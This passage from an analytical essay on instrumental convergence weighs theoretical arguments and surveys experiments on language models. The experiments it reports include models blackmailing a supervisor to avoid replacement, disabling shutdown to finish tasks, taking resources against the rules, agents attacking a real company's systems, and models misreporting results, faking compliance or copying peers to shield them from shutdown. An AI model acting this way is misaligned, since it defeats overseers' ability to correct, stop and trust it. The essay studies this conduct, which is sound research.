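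How much an AI would have to care about people depends on whether it has already taken control, because a slight concern might affect what it does afterwards without being enough to make it give up the takeover. Even an AI that cared about people might seek power over them if it believed it could look after them better. Thorstad's objection therefore works best against people who infer catastrophe from convergence alone, without describing the AI's goals or opportunities.

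### Goals that come from training

All these results depend on how goals are counted. Gallow's assumption that the values of different histories are independent is especially strong. Under it, two histories that differ only in the position of one grain of sand would get unrelated values, and it is hard to imagine a training process that would produce such a goal. Tarsney avoids this assumption but derives fewer predictions. None of these methods, including Turner's shuffled rewards, was meant to imitate how developers train an AI.

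Thorstad gives an example of how shuffling an agent's values can mislead. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Suppose we add blackmail and murder, which he values at −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the act he values most. He is no more likely to commit a crime as a result, because he got his values from his upbringing and not from a shuffle.

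The same may be true of AIs. Thorstad argues that a capable AI with reasonably good training could reliably learn that accepting shutdown is better than disempowering humanity, even if resisting would be better under most shuffles of its goal. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, it refused to give people tumours for research, though this is weak evidence about what a much more powerful system would do. His argument requires AIs to acquire the right values as well as the right knowledge.

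Training could make convergent behaviour more or less common than it would be if goals were random. Developers reward AIs for finishing tasks, and an AI usually has to stay on and have enough computing power to finish one, so survival and resources may be useful for trained goals more often than for random ones. But developers can also reward an AI for accepting correction or for using only what a task requires.

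Suppose training makes nine AIs in ten willing to accept shutdown and leaves the tenth with a goal nobody can predict. If the chance that the tenth resists is 10/11, as in the simple case, about 9% of all the AIs will resist. The random-goal model provides only the 10/11, so the one-in-ten figure has to come from evidence about training. Even the tenth AI's goal probably won't be random. The system that kept collecting useless keys in a maze, for instance, did so because keys had been scarce during training.

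Neither Tarsney nor Gallow claims that real AIs will have random goals. Tarsney says their values may predictably lead them to avoid seeking power, or to use it well. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and thinks that a serious estimate of the danger requires empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything at all.

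## What tests on current AI models show

The theorems don't show what real AI systems will want, but researchers have now tested language models in situations where the models could resist shutdown, take resources without permission, share with others or attack them. Few of these researchers set out to test whether the behaviour depends on the model's goal, so the results need careful interpretation.

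### What an experiment would have to do

To test whether a behaviour is convergent, researchers would keep the situation fixed, change the model's goal, and see whether the behaviour persists. Suppose a model learns that its operator will switch it off in an hour. Its goal is to solve maths problems in one run, and to translate a novel or keep a greenhouse warm in others. If the model tries to stay on under nearly all of 50 such goals, this supports the view that avoiding shutdown is convergent. But if all 50 goals amount to finishing a document by a deadline, the result would be little more informative than testing one goal.

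The researchers would also need runs in which staying on no longer helps, for instance because another system is ready to keep the greenhouse warm. These runs would help them separate several explanations.

| Why the model resists shutdown | If its goal changes | If staying on no longer helps | If the order to accept shutdown is clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reasons that staying on serves its goal | Resists whenever staying on helps | Stops | Stops if obedience is part of its goal |
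| It imitates human writing or follows a habit from training | Resists if the situation looks familiar | Resists | May still resist |
| It misunderstands which instruction comes first | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Stops |

If a model suspects it is being tested, it may behave unusually well or act the way the scenario seems to call for, which can distort any of these results. None of the studies below meets the full standard, but several meet part of it.

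### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms. It varied whether the firm's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the firm was about to replace the model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Claude Opus 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

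When faced with both a goal conflict and the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models also did harm when they faced only one of the two.

A model whose assigned goal conflicts with the firm's has an obvious reason to interfere, since the firm will otherwise prevent it from doing what it was told to do. If there is no conflict and the replacement will do the same work, keeping the old model running adds little to the assigned goal, so blackmail in that case looks more like a learned response than a way to achieve that goal.

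The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and almost no other way out, so a model trained on human fiction might simply continue the plot. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The model may therefore behave better when it suspects it is being tested, though the two groups of runs could also differ in other ways.

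### Shutdown during a task

To test resistance to shutdown in an ordinary task, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to answer more problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

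The researchers then changed the instructions.

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Put this above every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in the same environment. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they made clear that accepting shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

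Thorstad adds that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when they were told how to comply. They also stopped when they were told the reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them. This is strong evidence against a fixed urge to survive, because learning that they would be wiped should have strengthened such an urge.

The most natural explanation is that the models were trying to finish the task and were uncertain whether the shutdown order took priority over it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) similarly attributes the behaviour in tests by Anthropic, Palisade and Apollo Research to models pursuing goals with tools and an understanding of their situation, not to a survival instinct. This explanation fits Palisade's results better than it fits blackmail by a model whose goal isn't under threat.

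Resisting shutdown to finish a maths test is still instrumental reasoning, and the same reasoning would apply to almost any unfinished task. But Palisade varied the wording of the instructions and kept the task the same, so we can't tell from its study how many other goals would produce the same resistance. The models' response to clearer orders suggests that a goal that includes obedience would not produce it.

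### Breaking rules at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to make the test situations as ordinary as possible. They gave ten models seven kinds of office and computing work, such as submitting a job to a shared cluster or saving a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, for instance taking another team's credits without approval. Some shortcuts involved resisting shutdown or acquiring resources, while others were merely convenient.

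Each task had eight versions, which differed in whether anyone was watching, how clear the rules were, how much was at stake, whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it was useful, and whether the official procedure worked. With three runs of each version, there were 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the files and settings afterwards to see what the model had done, so the result didn't depend on what the model said about its motives.

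The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking it in 17% of their runs, while the other eight models took it in about 2% of theirs. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models broke the rules more often when nothing else would complete the task, which is good evidence for means-end reasoning. We would also expect this from models whose training rewarded finishing tasks. Comparing tasks can't isolate the effect of the goal, because the tasks also differed in their tools, rules and shortcuts.

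*SchemeArena* (2026) compared agents with and without an explicit long-term goal. Having such a goal raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in four models, while pressure added little. This suggests that having a long-term goal greatly increases scheming, but leaves open whether the particular goal matters.

Models have also broken rules outside simulated offices. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published that August, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The attack did real harm, so it can't be dismissed as role-play. But the agents were all working on the same evaluation, so it too provides little evidence about other goals.

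### What prompts and training change

InstrumentalEval (2025) is a benchmark of 76 test scenarios covering deception, evading shutdown, breaking into computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned. Another AI judges whether each answer proposes or endorses such a strategy. The benchmark therefore measures what models write, which might differ from what they would do if they had the opportunity.

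Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ended each scenario with one of two short instructions. The first was to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first, and the second was to be transparent and accept human control. The larger of two Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions gave instrumental answers 81.7% of the time with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. For a model of the same size without that training, the rate fell only from 60% to 25%.

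Most of this change comes from the model following the prompt. The first ending is nearly an instruction to behave instrumentally and the second forbids it, so neither shows what the model would do without such prompting. The comparison does show that a reported rate can depend heavily on a sentence or two unrelated to the model's final goal.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* kept the scenarios the same and varied the amount of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for answers that a program can check, as in maths and coding. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, instrumental answers became more common at first and then much rarer. If RLVR made models pursue goals more effectively, one might expect a steady increase instead.

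| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

A larger model in the same family also ended lower than it began, falling from 35.5% to 22.4%. Harmful-sounding wording and other features of the prompts' framing explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. But with 76 scenarios, one answer changes the result by 1.3 points. A second AI judge agreed with the first only 69% of the time on average, and 55% at step 200, which is little better than chance. Ambiguous answers may therefore explain part of the peak. The decline is more reliable and suggests that habits from training can greatly change these answers while the goals in the scenarios stay the same.

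### Survival and cooperation in simulated communities

Simulations can also measure cooperation and exploration. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents based on eight models on a grid where they had to collect energy to stay alive. The agents could move, reproduce, share energy or kill one another to get it. Their instructions included no goal, not even survival.

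In one test, two agents were next to each other with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83.3%. GPT-4.1 did neither. The models faced the same situation and were given no goal, so these differences must come from the models themselves, presumably from their training.

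Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change may mean its aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, but it could equally mean the model acts out whatever scene the prompt suggests. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

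In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure, and the direct route crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. Four of the eight models followed the instruction in only a third of trials, though three of these four had always followed it when the path was safe. This looks like putting survival before the task, but an agent that wanted only the treasure might also have stayed out of the zone. The agents that entered it got only about half as far as on the safe path, so many may have died before reaching the treasure.

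The simulations also provide some evidence about exploration. Agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while those based on GPT-4o kept moving around. Exploration beyond what an agent needs therefore seems to vary between models, as we would expect if it comes from training. The extra movement could also be a habit of choosing to move, without anything like curiosity.

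Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, came closest to varying the goal in a fixed situation. They created a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that worked in three factories, which at full capacity could produce only about as much as the agents needed to survive. Agents could explore, give each other resources, attack or form alliances. In each experiment, the researchers used the prompt to strengthen or weaken one of ten basic human values, such as benevolence, tradition or power.

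The population of agents quickly collapsed when they lacked benevolence or concern for security. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, while changing the weight on conformity made almost no difference. The population fell sharply once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence. The researchers also observed deception, power-seeking and self-preservation when they changed the most influential values.

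These results suggest that cooperation among such agents depends on what they value, even when cooperating would help them all survive. But telling agents to value power and then observing power-seeking is close to testing whether they follow instructions. The simulation also made some survival behaviour useful whatever the agents valued, because the community always needed resources to live. A better test of convergence would be to give agents goals unrelated to how they treat each other, such as making bricks or copying poems, and see whether they still share or attack.

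### Protecting other models and people

Models sometimes protect other models even when this doesn't help with their task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers gave eight models routine jobs that would lead to another model being shut down, such as grading its poor work or clearing files from a server. The models had information about their past dealings with the other model, but nobody asked them to protect it. All eight sometimes did so, by misreporting results, disabling the shutdown, pretending to comply or copying the other model to safety. The rate reached 99% in some conditions. The models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected peers they identified as uncooperative.

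The presence of a peer also affected self-preservation. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), in which the researchers summarise their work, reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when a peer was present, but rarely when alone. A peer's presence doesn't make staying on more useful for the task, so the difference is hard to explain as means-end reasoning.

The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human loyalty, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. A replication on five models supports the second explanation. In tests on four of them, its researchers replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, and found no significant difference between how often the models protected the AI and how often they protected the human. They also followed a version of OLMo-3-7B through three stages of training.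 The combined rate of misbehaviour barely changed, though copying the peer became rarer and pretending to comply became more common.

This behaviour is more like Christiano's kindness than like trade, since the models got nothing in return. It is some evidence that AIs trained on human text can develop a concern for others that nobody assigned to them. But protecting a colleague from a bad grade is very different from giving up progress on the model's own goals, and the tests don't show whether the concern would survive a large conflict with those goals.

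### From language models to stronger optimisers

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the case for instrumental convergence doesn't apply to language models. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so evolution gave them a drive to survive. Language models get their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values from text, and he thinks they have no motive of their own to preserve themselves or compete. He also argues that no computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, because there are too many possible outcomes.

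The experiments partly support Heylighen's argument. The models in Palisade's test usually stopped resisting once they understood what people wanted. But a goal from a prompt was enough to make some of them resist, and an agent doesn't need to evaluate every outcome to see that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off. His argument also barely covers AIs that developers train to pursue their own long-term projects.

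Agreement among today's models is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because they learned from much of the same text and had similar training afterwards. Ten models that resist shutdown therefore don't provide as much evidence as ten minds with unrelated goals would. The models may all have learned to resist from the same stories about robots. Similar training could also hide convergence, if every developer trains its models to accept correction.

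Current models reason about how to reach their goals, but they also act on associations that don't help them do so. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door and reach its goal. It was also drawn to goal-like objects that were no use to it, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. A far more capable optimiser would be less likely to waste effort on such objects unless it valued them for their own sake. We can't yet tell which of the models' more humanlike habits, such as protecting a colleague, would also disappear as models become more capable.

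Comparing weaker and stronger models is inconclusive. In Palisade's study, the three most capable models resisted most. In Hoscilowicz's study, larger models gave slightly fewer instrumental answers when told to accept control, but the difference for the instruction-trained pair was only about one answer. A stronger model may be better at finding ways to avoid shutdown, at understanding that its operators want it to comply, and at recognising a test. These abilities push the results in different directions.

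Researchers could learn more by training copies of one model to pursue different goals, then giving each copy the same opportunity to gather resources or cooperate. This would test goals acquired in training, which an instruction in a prompt may not override. But all the copies would have first been trained on the same human text, so even a clear result would apply more directly to the next generation of language models than to a paperclip maximizer.
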